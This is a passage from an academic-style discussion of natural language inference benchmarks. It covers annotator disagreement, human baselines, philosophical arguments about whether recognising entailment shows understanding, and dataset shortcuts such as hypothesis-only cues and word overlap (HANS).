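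If people disagree only through carelessness, the ratings for a pair should scatter around one value. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. For about 20% of the pairs, the more flexible model had a substantial second cluster, and where the two models differed, it generally predicted the set-aside ratings better. In one such pair, people disagreed over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. The two clusters are groups with different opinions, and averaging their ratings gives a value that hardly anyone chose.

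People disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, most people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a large group decided that it ruled out picnicking. Longer texts are also more tiring to read, so this result is less certain than the finding of two clusters.

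In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MultiNLI items. They chose items on which only three of the original five labels had agreed. To keep out careless workers, they required a perfect score on five easy questions, gave further practice, and mixed items with known answers into the real work. They stopped anyone whose accuracy on those items fell below 75%.

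One premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label was entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of 100 new voters chose neutral. In another pair, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The new voters split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. Their majority differed from the old label on 25% of the SNLI items they voted on, and somewhat more often on the MultiNLI items. The changed labels make up only about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the MultiNLI one. Madaan and colleagues later used the MultiNLI items to rescore Llama.

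To get a human baseline, Nie, Zhou and Bansal had a new group of people label 200 items from each set, collecting another 100 labels per item. The table gives percentage accuracy against both the old and the new labels.

| | SNLI items, original label | SNLI items, 100-vote label | MultiNLI items, original label | MultiNLI items, 100-vote label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 74.9 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 63.5 |
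| People | 77.5 | 94 | 66 | 86 |

RoBERTa's answers to the MultiNLI items score about as well as people's against the original labels, but more than 22 points lower than people's against the new ones. The second comparison is somewhat unfair because RoBERTa was trained on labels of the original kind. It also compares the model with a crowd rather than an individual. Two groups of 100 people will usually reach the same majority label, but two individuals have an even chance of disagreeing on the parachute item.

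Accuracy also fell as people disagreed more, from about 90% on the items with most agreement to about 50% on those with least. Most of the models' remaining errors were therefore on items where a "wrong" answer is one that a minority of people chose.

An alternative is to ask whether a model spreads its probability over the labels as a population spreads its votes. Nie, Zhou and Bansal measured this with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If *p* is the distribution of human votes, *q* the model's probabilities and *m* the average of the two, the distance is

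√(½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*m*)), where KL(*p*‖*m*) = Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*).

The sum runs over the three labels, and the distance is 0 when the distributions are identical. On the MultiNLI items, the distributions from two groups of people were 0.07 apart. RoBERTa's distribution was 0.31 from the human one, slightly worse than the 0.30 for a baseline that gives every label the same probability.

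In November 2024 Madaan and colleagues returned to the question with much larger models. They read 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong according to the official labels, and found all of them open to interpretation. One premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction. Llama chose neutral, as did 31 of the 100 ChaosNLI voters.

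Forty items is a small sample, and researchers who look for ambiguity in a model's errors will probably find some. They would probably find it in some of the correct answers too. In an example from Madaan and colleagues, Llama got credit for choosing contradiction on a pair where more people had chosen entailment. Still, if most of the remaining errors on MultiNLI are on ambiguous items, a further rise in the score would be weak evidence of better reasoning.

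Madaan and colleagues also found that the larger models' label distributions were closer to people's than those of the smaller models or BERT were. Even so, the larger models' distributions were much further from people's than one group of people's was from another's. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the result may not hold for the chat models most people use.

### Human and model judgments in 2026

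Newer models show a similar gap when the task is to judge how likely a hypothesis is. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments on 210 pairs whose hypothesis is more or less likely given the premise, such as a drought followed by dying crops or by contaminated water. Between 25 and 30 people rated each hypothesis from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each one 30 times.

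The models' typical ratings matched people's when people thought the hypothesis very likely or very unlikely, but not in between, because the models rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. A second group of people did reproduce the first group's mid-scale ratings. The models' ratings also varied much less than people's, and neither higher randomness settings nor instructions to adopt a persona produced human-like variation.

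The lack of variation is weaker evidence than it looks, because asking one model 30 times is more like asking one person 30 times than asking 30 people, and nobody would expect one person's ratings to vary as much as a population's. Pooling all eight models brought the ratings closer to people's, but a difference remained. The lack of middle ratings is harder to explain this way, because it concerns the typical rating rather than the spread.

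Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found a much more favourable result on a different task in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They used 100 texts for each of 14 yes-or-no classification tasks from political science, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts independently, and 13 models labelled them from the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

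On the seven tasks where people agreed more, average agreement was 0.61 between people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between models and people, leaving out one old, weak model. On the other seven tasks, agreement was only 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between the same models and people. Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. In the first group of tasks, the models matched a given person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when they did not.

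Unclear instructions were part of the problem. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote them for one task, agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level. Clearer instructions might also raise agreement on NLI prompts that don't explain "neutral".

These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A yes-or-no label hides differences of degree, since a person who thinks a hypothesis 60% likely and a model that puts it at 95% would both answer "likely". Political texts are also not NLI pairs, and the three coders had no training as a team. But comparing a model with individual people, and people with each other, supports a score claim more fairly than comparing both with a doubtful answer key. This comparison still covers only answers, so it doesn't test the process claim.

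### Whether to match people's mistakes

If people are the standard, it matters whether the standard includes their mistakes. FraCaS is useful here because specialists decided its answers without a vote. Amblard and colleagues translated it into French and asked volunteers to judge the problems. The seven people who completed all 342 problems were unanimous on 43.5% of them, and at least three quarters of the answers agreed on 69%.

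On a selection of 15 problems, the answers differed most from the official ones when the official answer was "Don't know". English, Greek and Slovenian speakers had shown the same tendency in an earlier experiment. One of these problems has the premise "John is a former successful university student" and asks whether John is a university student. He may have left university, or he may still be there but no longer be successful. Someone who answers "no" has chosen the first reading, which is not obviously a failure of reasoning.

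Another problem states that all mice are small animals, all elephants are large animals, Mickey is a large mouse and Dumbo is a small elephant. It then asks whether Dumbo is larger than Mickey. The official answer is "yes", but some of the French speakers disagreed. Amblard and colleagues mention a tension between what the sentences support and what people already know. A system that copied the majority answer on every problem would reproduce people's mistakes as well as their reasonable readings.

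A better-known mistake is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Kamath and colleagues cite experiments from 1983 in which people often accepted invalid syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion) when the conclusions were believable. For example, "Every cat is an animal. Some animals are pets. So some cats are pets." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same argument about whales has true premises and a false conclusion. In NLI terms, both versions are neutral. Someone with belief bias would accept the cat version and reject the whale version.

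For the process claim to hold, a system should show the same bias. Mistakes are better evidence of a shared process than right answers, because far fewer methods produce the same pattern of errors than produce the right answer. They still aren't conclusive. A language model could be biased toward believable conclusions because they are common in its training text, which may or may not resemble the reason people prefer them.

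The ability claim doesn't require a system to share the bias, and a system without it would reason better. People who accept the cat argument can still reason, so finding the same error in a model doesn't by itself show that the model can't.

### A definition that includes the process

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, propose a definition stricter than the score claim. A system has human-level competence at a task if and only if it meets three conditions:

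- **Correctness:** it performs the task correctly.
- **Relevance:** it relies mainly on information that a competent human speaker would also find relevant.
- **Consistency:** it keeps doing so when the material changes in ways that do not trouble competent speakers.

The definition allows for occasional errors. It also allows a system to use patterns that people had never noticed, as long as experts would later accept them as valid. The system's process therefore has to be legitimate, but it doesn't have to be the one humans use. The word-matching program fails the relevance and consistency criteria. The logic program meets both for the sentences it can translate, which seems right.

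Ray Choudhury and colleagues applied the definition to five BERT-type models that answered questions about short texts. One question was which of two films came out earlier. When the researchers changed "earlier" to "later", which reverses the answer, the best model's score fell only from 99.4 to 98.9. When they used comparison words absent from the training data, the score fell to 77.2. A reader who understands "younger" also understands "more junior", so the model failed on consistency despite its nearly perfect score on the original questions.

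Relevance was much harder to check. The researchers used two methods that estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer. The methods gave opposite results on whether the smaller or the larger models relied more on the relevant words. At least one must be misleading, and there was no independent way to tell which.

The definition has further difficulties when applied to NLI. Judging correctness requires an agreed answer, which the parachute item lacks. Judging relevance requires agreement about which background knowledge a reader may use, and experts could not agree on that even for the Marlboro item. Judging consistency requires knowing which changes trouble people. Outside simple cases such as "more junior", someone has to test people on the changed items to find out, which brings back all the problems of human baselines.

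The relevance condition is worth keeping as a source of evidence, even though current methods for checking it are unreliable. Researchers can test only some of the changes that people can handle, and knowing what a system relies on helps predict how it will do on the rest. If they could test every such change, the condition might be unnecessary, because it would be hard to dispute that a system that stayed correct through all of them had the ability, whatever it relied on.

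## Whether recognising entailment is necessary for understanding, and whether it is enough

Even if an NLI score perfectly measured the ability to recognise entailment, we would still need an argument linking that ability to understanding. Computational linguists offered one before the large benchmarks existed, in a cautious version and a stronger one.

### Two claims about inference and understanding

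The cautious version comes from researchers at PARC, a laboratory in Palo Alto, who wanted software to find duplicate and conflicting entries in a collection of repair tips for printers and photocopiers. Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues (2003), in *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*, propose the detection of entailment and contradiction as a "minimal, necessary criterion" for understanding language. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

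1. Understanding a text involves two abilities. One is relating it to the world, which means knowing what the world would have to be like if the text were true. The other is relating it to other texts, which means telling where they agree or disagree.
2. Someone who can relate two texts to each other can recognise an entailment or contradiction between them.
3. So anyone who understands two texts can recognise an entailment or contradiction between them.
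4. So anyone who can't recognise it has not understood both texts.
5. Detecting entailment and contradiction directly measures only the ability to relate texts to each other.
6. So this detection is necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

Their example is the pair "No civilians were killed in the Najaf suicide bombing" and "Two civilians died in the Najaf suicide bombing". They argue that anyone who misses the contradiction cannot have understood the sentences.

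Condoravdi and colleagues also ask whether recognising entailment might be only a by-product of understanding, as clear skin is a by-product of curing measles. Clear skin is a poor measure of a cure because bleach or make-up can also remove or hide the spots. The researchers give two reasons to think entailment is different. First, drawing inferences intuitively seems to be part of understanding. Second, standard logic links the rules for deriving one sentence from another to an account of which situations make each sentence true, so the ability to detect entailments is tied to the ability to relate sentences to situations. However, the "situations" in logic are abstract structures, not real events such as bombings.

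In *Using the Framework*, the report that introduced the FraCaS problems, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) say that inference tasks are the best test of a system's semantic competence, meaning its grasp of what sentences mean. They regard inferential ability as more than a central sign of semantic competence, because it is "in fact centrally constitutive of it". In other words, drawing inferences is part of grasping meaning.

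A later chapter of the report gives the reasoning under the slogan "no semantics without logic". Programs of the time translated sentences into formulas so that they could work out what followed from them. Even a theory that states only when a sentence is true needs inference, because testing the theory means checking whether the sentence follows from descriptions of situations in which speakers would call it true. This is a good argument that a theory of meaning is incomplete without a theory of inference, but it is less clearly an argument about what happens in a person who understands a sentence.

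The two claims have different consequences for a system that has the ability to recognise entailment and for one that lacks it.

| Claim about recognising entailment | System that has the ability | System that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for understanding but not sufficient | may or may not understand | does not understand |
| Part of what semantic competence consists in | has part of that competence | lacks a central part of it |

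If recognising entailment is part of understanding, rather than only necessary for it, a system that has this ability deserves more credit. A system that lacks it may also deserve a less harsh judgement, since it could still have other parts of understanding. But on either view, a benchmark score is evidence about a system's understanding only if the score results from the system's ability to recognise entailment, or from its lack of that ability.

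Cooper and colleagues thought that solving their short problems "should perhaps not be counted for very much", because finding the relevant premises in a long text is much harder. They also wanted tests to include invalid inferences, since a system that always answered "yes" would do well on a test without them.

### Understanding without recognising

Taken literally, the claim that understanding requires recognising entailment is false. Condoravdi and colleagues remark that they know what it would take for a certain conjecture about pairs of prime numbers to be true, but have no idea how to tell whether it is. Someone in that position can understand both the axioms of arithmetic and the conjecture without knowing whether the axioms entail it. More generally, Cooper and colleagues point out that no procedure can decide, for every premise and hypothesis that even elementary logic can express,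 whether the hypothesis follows, and that natural language can express at least as much.

People who understand sentences still get some fairly easy inferences from them wrong, which is a problem even for a defender who limits the claim to easy inferences like the Najaf one. For example, some of the French speakers who tried the FraCaS problems did not accept that Dumbo, a small elephant, is larger than Mickey, a large mouse, though they surely understood "small" and "elephant".

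The defender's best reply is that people can fail to use an ability they have. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), separates a disposition to respond sensibly from a capacity to do so. A paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, lacks the disposition but has the capacity, and would respond sensibly if their internal condition changed. Similarly, a volunteer whose ideas about Dumbo interfere may be able to recognise the entailment but fail to do so on that occasion.

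This saves the claim that recognising entailment is necessary for understanding, but it also means that a wrong answer no longer proves the ability is missing. Repeated errors on the simplest pairs would be harder to excuse. If someone regularly accepted both "All the guests have left" and "Some of the guests are still here", about the same party at the same moment, it would be reasonable to doubt that they knew what "all" means.

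Missing knowledge can also cause errors. Someone who doesn't know that belladonna and deadly nightshade are the same plant won't see that an instruction to uproot one entails an instruction to uproot the other. Condoravdi and colleagues suggest that this is a failure of botanical knowledge, not of language understanding. That is reasonable, but if defenders of the necessity claim can blame every failure on ignorance of some fact, no failure will count against a system. Testing the claim requires items that depend on language alone, which Condoravdi and colleagues admit are extraordinarily hard to construct.

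Another difficulty arises with one of their own candidates, the pair "Corrosion caused intermittent electrical contact" and "Corrosion prevented continuous electrical contact". They treat the sentences as potentially equivalent because "intermittent" means "not continuous", but a footnote describes a reading on which the two contradict each other. On that reading, corrosion creates a short circuit that comes and goes in the first sentence, but keeps interrupting a proper connection in the second. A person who answers "contradiction" may therefore have understood both sentences very well.

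Young children raise a different problem, because they can presumably understand many sentences before they have any concept of one sentence following from another. If a three-year-old hears her father say there are no biscuits left, and her brother then says there are two in the tin, she may well protest or go and look. She would have noticed the conflict, but she could not label the pair "contradiction", and the label "neutral" would mean nothing to her. Adults without training in logic have a milder form of the same difficulty, which may partly explain why the French speakers had trouble with "Don't know" answers.

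An NLI test measures how well a person or system labels inferences, which means judging how two sentences are related according to someone's instructions about what the labels cover. Drawing an inference is different, because it means coming to believe, reject or do something as a result of what one has understood. Of the two, only drawing inferences is a plausible requirement for understanding.

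Cooper and colleagues give a good reason to think that understanding requires recognising entailment. A sentence of under twenty words can have thousands of readings, counting every combination of possible word meanings and grammatical structures, yet people seldom notice more than one. They seem to rule out the others as inconsistent or implausible. In "The dog chased the ball until it burst", for example, "it" could grammatically refer to the dog, but readers settle on the ball at once. Someone who couldn't draw such inferences would often be unable to work out what a sentence says.

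A language model that follows a long story correctly but mislabels short NLI pairs may be drawing inferences but labelling them badly. If so, its low score is a poor reason to deny that it understands.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Condoravdi and colleagues say that recognising entailment is not enough for understanding because it leaves out a text's relation to the world. Their measles comparison suggests a separate worry, that a system could give the right labels without recognising anything. Block describes an extreme case.

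Block imagines programmers who list every hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many different strings of words in an hour. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine replies sensibly to everything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

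He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is brilliant, because the grandmasters chose them.

An NLI version of the machine would be simpler. It would be a table of every premise-hypothesis pair up to a certain length, each labelled by experts, and it would score 100% on any test that used the experts' labels and stayed within that length. Deleting one entry would leave the others unchanged, whereas a person who forgot what "every" means would mislabel a vast number of pairs. The independence of the entries is a good reason to deny that the table draws inferences.

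*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if that is right about conversation, the argument helps little with NLI, where the only behaviour to examine is a choice among three labels.

Another common objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a conversation such a machine could handle. He estimates that English carries about 5 bits of information per word, which at 200 words a minute is 16.7 bits per second. A conversation of *t* seconds can therefore go in about 2^(16.7*t*) ways. If the machine's storage is a sphere of radius *r*, the longest conversation it can cover is

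*t* = log₂(α*r*³)/β,

where β is 16.7 bits per second and α measures how densely the machine stores information. Because of the logarithm, extra storage hardly helps. A machine the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres wide, could cover 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times larger in this calculation, the machine would gain less than a second. The stored replies also have to reach the interrogator no faster than light, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds.

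Block had anticipated this kind of objection. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a concept means. He and Shieber can both be right, since passing the test is not the same as being intelligent, yet no actual machine could get through a long conversation by looking up its replies.

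NLI items are much shorter than conversations, so physical limits on storage are a weaker argument against a system that looks up its answers. An average SNLI pair has about 22 words, or 110 bits by Shieber's estimate, so there are roughly 10³³ likely pairs. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, a more realistic density that Shieber also considers, the labels for all these pairs would fill a sphere about 80 kilometres in radius. No one will build such a store or label the pairs, so a system that does well on newly written items must be doing something other than looking them up.

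A published benchmark has a fixed set of items, and all of SNLI, labels included, would fit on a memory stick. A system that has already seen those items could therefore answer them from a stored table, even though no table could cover an open-ended set of items.

A system also does not need a complete table to do well without understanding. Block suggests a smaller machine that combines some stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords. Shortcuts that exploit annotation artifacts are tricks of this kind, and they need very little storage.

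### Inference without a connection to the world

A system can also work out what follows from a sentence without linking the words to anything in the world. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2017), in *A Type-Theoretical system for the FraCaS test suite*, agree with the FraCaS report that inferential ability is part of semantic competence. They used Coq to build a logic-based system in which the answer depends on whether the premises prove the hypothesis or its negation. It got 83% of 174 FraCaS problems right.

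This is much closer to reasoning than a stored table, because the same few rules for "every" or "most" produce the answers to many problems. But in the system's formulas, a common noun such as "Irishman" stands only for some property that unspecified objects may have. If someone replaced "Irishman" with "tenor" throughout a problem whose proof used no facts about Irishmen, the proof would still work.

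Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from linguistic form, such as written text, can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. Communicative intents are about things outside language, so in their view text alone does not contain enough information to learn the pairing.

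"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

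Unlike Block's machine, the octopus is supposed to fail eventually. Bender and Koller predict that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose any system that learned only from form. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" The chat models of 2026 can answer such a question with sensible advice. That counts against treating GPT-2's answer as a sign of a permanent limit, but it doesn't refute the argument, because developers also train these models on people's ratings of their answers and often on images. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from such additional information.

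They make a similar exception for NLI. A training set that marks pairs as "entailed" supplies a relation between texts that plain text does not. They say that, depending on one's perspective, a system trained on it has either learned to find instances of the relation without understanding the texts, or received a signal that goes beyond pure form. Their argument is therefore a poor basis for saying that a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI cannot have learned any meaning. It better supports a more modest conclusion, that judging how sentences relate to each other does not test whether a system can connect them to anything besides other sentences.

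Some philosophers would reject even this, because they think a sentence's meaning is its role in inference: what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. This view, associated with Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, is most attractive for words like "and". Someone who infers A and also B from "A and B", and infers "A and B" from A together with B, seems to know everything about what "and" means. If all words were like this, recognising entailments would be enough for understanding after all.

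"Coconut" is harder, as the swap of "Irishman" and "tenor" suggests. A defender of the view can reply that the role of "coconut" includes inferences that depend on its content, such as that coconuts are fruit, that they grow on palms, and that one falling on somebody's head would hurt. With enough inferences like these, no other word would have quite the same role. Many defenders also include the steps from seeing a coconut to saying that there is one, and from hearing a request for a coconut to fetching it.

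If those steps count, a test made only of sentence pairs cannot cover the whole role. If they don't count, grasping all the entailments would be enough, but a benchmark samples only a tiny number of them. So even under the theory of meaning most favourable to NLI, a high score does not prove understanding.

### Turing's opposite conclusion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He considered the objection that the test is unfair to machines because they might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. A man pretending to be a machine would likewise soon give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing thought this objection very strong, but replied that "we need not be troubled" by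 it if some machine could do well in the test.

He therefore treated passing as enough and failing as inconclusive, which is the reverse of the argument by Condoravdi and colleagues.

| Position | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Condoravdi and colleagues, on detecting entailment | inconclusive | shows a lack of understanding |
| Turing, on the imitation game | enough | inconclusive |
| Block, on sensible conversation | inconclusive | inconclusive |

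The word "enough" needs some care. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he offered the imitation game as a replacement, not as a proof of thinking.

Turing's position is logically compatible with that of Condoravdi and colleagues because their tests are so different. Turing's interrogator can ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move and can follow up on a strange answer, so it is hard to see how a system without understanding could do well for long. In an NLI test, the system answers the same question about one prepared pair of texts after another. Turing's reason for accepting a pass therefore doesn't apply to NLI, but his reason for discounting a failure does, since a system can lose marks just by interpreting the labels differently from the annotators.

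Both results can be evidence even if neither is proof. In a 2006 article, Shieber accepts that passing a Turing test cannot logically entail intelligence, but argues that the test can still reveal the extra conditions its critics demand if one relaxes the standard of proof. The measles comparison supports the same view of NLI. A doctor who sees the spots fade has learned something about the infection, provided the spots have not been covered with make-up. How much an NLI score shows about understanding likewise depends on what else could have produced it.

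## What else can produce a high score

A false pass is a high score by a system that lacks the ability being tested. To find out how common false passes are, researchers have looked for shortcuts, which are ways to score well on NLI benchmarks without drawing inferences, and then for signs that real systems use them. Proving that systems rely on a shortcut takes a further experiment, though people often cite the shortcut's existence as proof.

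### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

Judging whether one sentence follows from another should require reading both. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the words and two-word sequences in the hypothesis, without the premise. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on matched MultiNLI and 52.3% on mismatched MultiNLI, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on each.

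It could do this because of the habits of the workers who wrote the sentences. To write an entailed hypothesis, they often made the premise vaguer, turning a dog into an "animal" or an exact number into "some". For a neutral one, they added a detail that the premise left open, such as a purpose. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was doing it "to help provide for her family". Besides negations, contradictions often contained "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their example about two dogs in a field used "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

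These results show that a system could get a fairly good score from artifacts alone. To see whether stronger systems depended on them, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into "easy" ones that the classifier got right and "hard" ones that it got wrong. ESIM, the 2017 neural network, scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI items and 71.3% on the hard ones, and 86.2% and 59.3% on matched MultiNLI. A system that used only the classifier's cues would score close to zero on the hard items, so ESIM must also have used the premise. The artifacts probably helped it, but perhaps by less than the gap suggests, because mislabelled and ambiguous pairs are likely to be more common among the hard items.

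A later comparison supports this suspicion. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) tested models on samples of just under 300 easy and 300 hard SNLI items. A fine-tuned RoBERTa fell from 98.9% on the easy items to 83.1% on the hard ones, and GPT-4o fell from 96.3% to 85.6%. The researchers had not fine-tuned GPT-4o on SNLI, so its drop is harder to attribute to the workers' habits, although it could have learned some of them in its general training.

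The same study also replaced every premise with "Something is happening". Almost nothing follows from that sentence, so a system that reasoned from it would answer "neutral" nearly every time and match about a third of the original labels on both easy and hard items. RoBERTa matched 51.4% of the labels on the easy items and 28.1% on the hard ones, which is good evidence that it was taking cues from the hypothesis. The gap was smaller, 45.5% against 37.0%, for a system in which GPT-4o judged each hypothesis against computer-generated pictures of the premise.

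Datasets other than SNLI and MultiNLI also have this problem. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that models without access to the premise did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. The problem remains when a language model writes the items. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4. GPT-4 seems to have followed the human workers' habits more consistently than the workers did.

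ANLI is harder to solve from the hypothesis alone. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only ANLI's hypotheses in 2019, it averaged about 45% over the three rounds. Adding the premises hardly improved its scores on the second and third rounds. Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8-27B scored far higher on ANLI in 2026, so the kind of cues RoBERTa found in the hypotheses can't explain their scores, although a shortcut that uses both sentences still might.

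### Word overlap

The best-known shortcut of that kind is to answer "entailment" when the premise contains the words of the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a diagnostic test for three versions of this shortcut.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis made from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
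| Accept any unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Accept any complete grammatical unit, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues found that the first shortcut gives the right answer on 2,158 training items and the wrong answer on only 261. Many of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could get those right with another shortcut.

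HANS has 30,000 items, and the shortcuts give the right answer on exactly half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI itself. All four were nearly always right when the answer was "entailment". When it wasn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, though random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got every item wrong when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

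BERT may have failed on HANS despite being able to represent who did what to whom. Other work had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects. When McCoy and colleagues trained it on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new items like those in HANS, it did very well on HANS, so the original failure was largely a result of what MultiNLI had taught it. However, the extra training could create new shortcuts. When the added items included passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses but none that did, BERT got 0% on the passive sentences that did, apparently because it had learned to answer "not entailed" whenever the premise was passive.

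More recent tests give the same result for BERT and a much better one for larger models. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but 52% on HANS, where it answered "entailment" 94.7% of the time. GPT-4o, with no fine-tuning, scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS. A system that always followed the overlap rule would score 50% on HANS, so GPT-4o must usually have been doing something else.

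Even on HANS, a model's score can rise without better reasoning. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell to 75%. They concluded that the diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model more likely to reject an entailment. That helps on HANS, where the two sentences in each pair always look alike, but hurts elsewhere.

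Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested more directly whether models rely on particular cues. They had a language model suggest surface patterns in MultiNLI and kept ten that correlated with a label. They then had GPT-4o edit items to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and measured how much the trained model's predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing shared words lowered the probability of "entailment" by an average of up to 15 percentage points. These figures may be too high because an edit can also change other features of a sentence.

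The pattern most strongly associated with its label paired a premise containing a word like "always" or "every" with a hypothesis containing one like "never" or "no". Neither model relied on it, so a model doesn't necessarily learn a shortcut from a strong pattern in the data. Whether this pattern should count as a shortcut is also debatable, since "always" and "never" are often what makes two sentences contradict each other. BERT again scored about 52% on HANS, while RoBERTa scored 74.5%, so BERT's weakness is a poor guide even to other fine-tuned models of about the same age.

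### Training on one corpus and testing on another

A model that has learned to draw inferences should also draw them correctly on sentences from another benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI, MultiNLI or both, and tested each on corpora it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on average.

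That average is hard to interpret because it compares scores on different test sets. BERT trained on MultiNLI lost only 3.6 points when tested on SNLI, but SNLI is easier. A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training data. The table below does this using their accuracy figures.

| Model | Test set | Trained on the same corpus | Trained on the other corpus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
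| ESIM | SNLI | 88.0 | 66.4 | 21.6 |
| ESIM | MultiNLI | 76.8 | 59.2 | 17.6 |
| BERT | SNLI | 90.4 | 80.4 | 10.0 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 84.0 | 75.5 | 8.5 |

Since the two corpora used almost the same instructions and labels, much of ESIM's score seems to have depended on features specific to one corpus. BERT's score fell about half as much, probably because BERT had learned much about English before it was trained on any NLI items.

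The largest drops were on SICK, a set of 9,840 pairs constructed automatically from captions and video descriptions. BERT scored 56.9% on it after training on SNLI and 55.0% after training on MultiNLI. SICK's sentences are much like SNLI's, so unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to be the main reason. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that SICK uses a narrower definition of contradiction, closer to the logical one. A model that correctly applies the same-scene convention it learned from SNLI will therefore lose marks on SICK.

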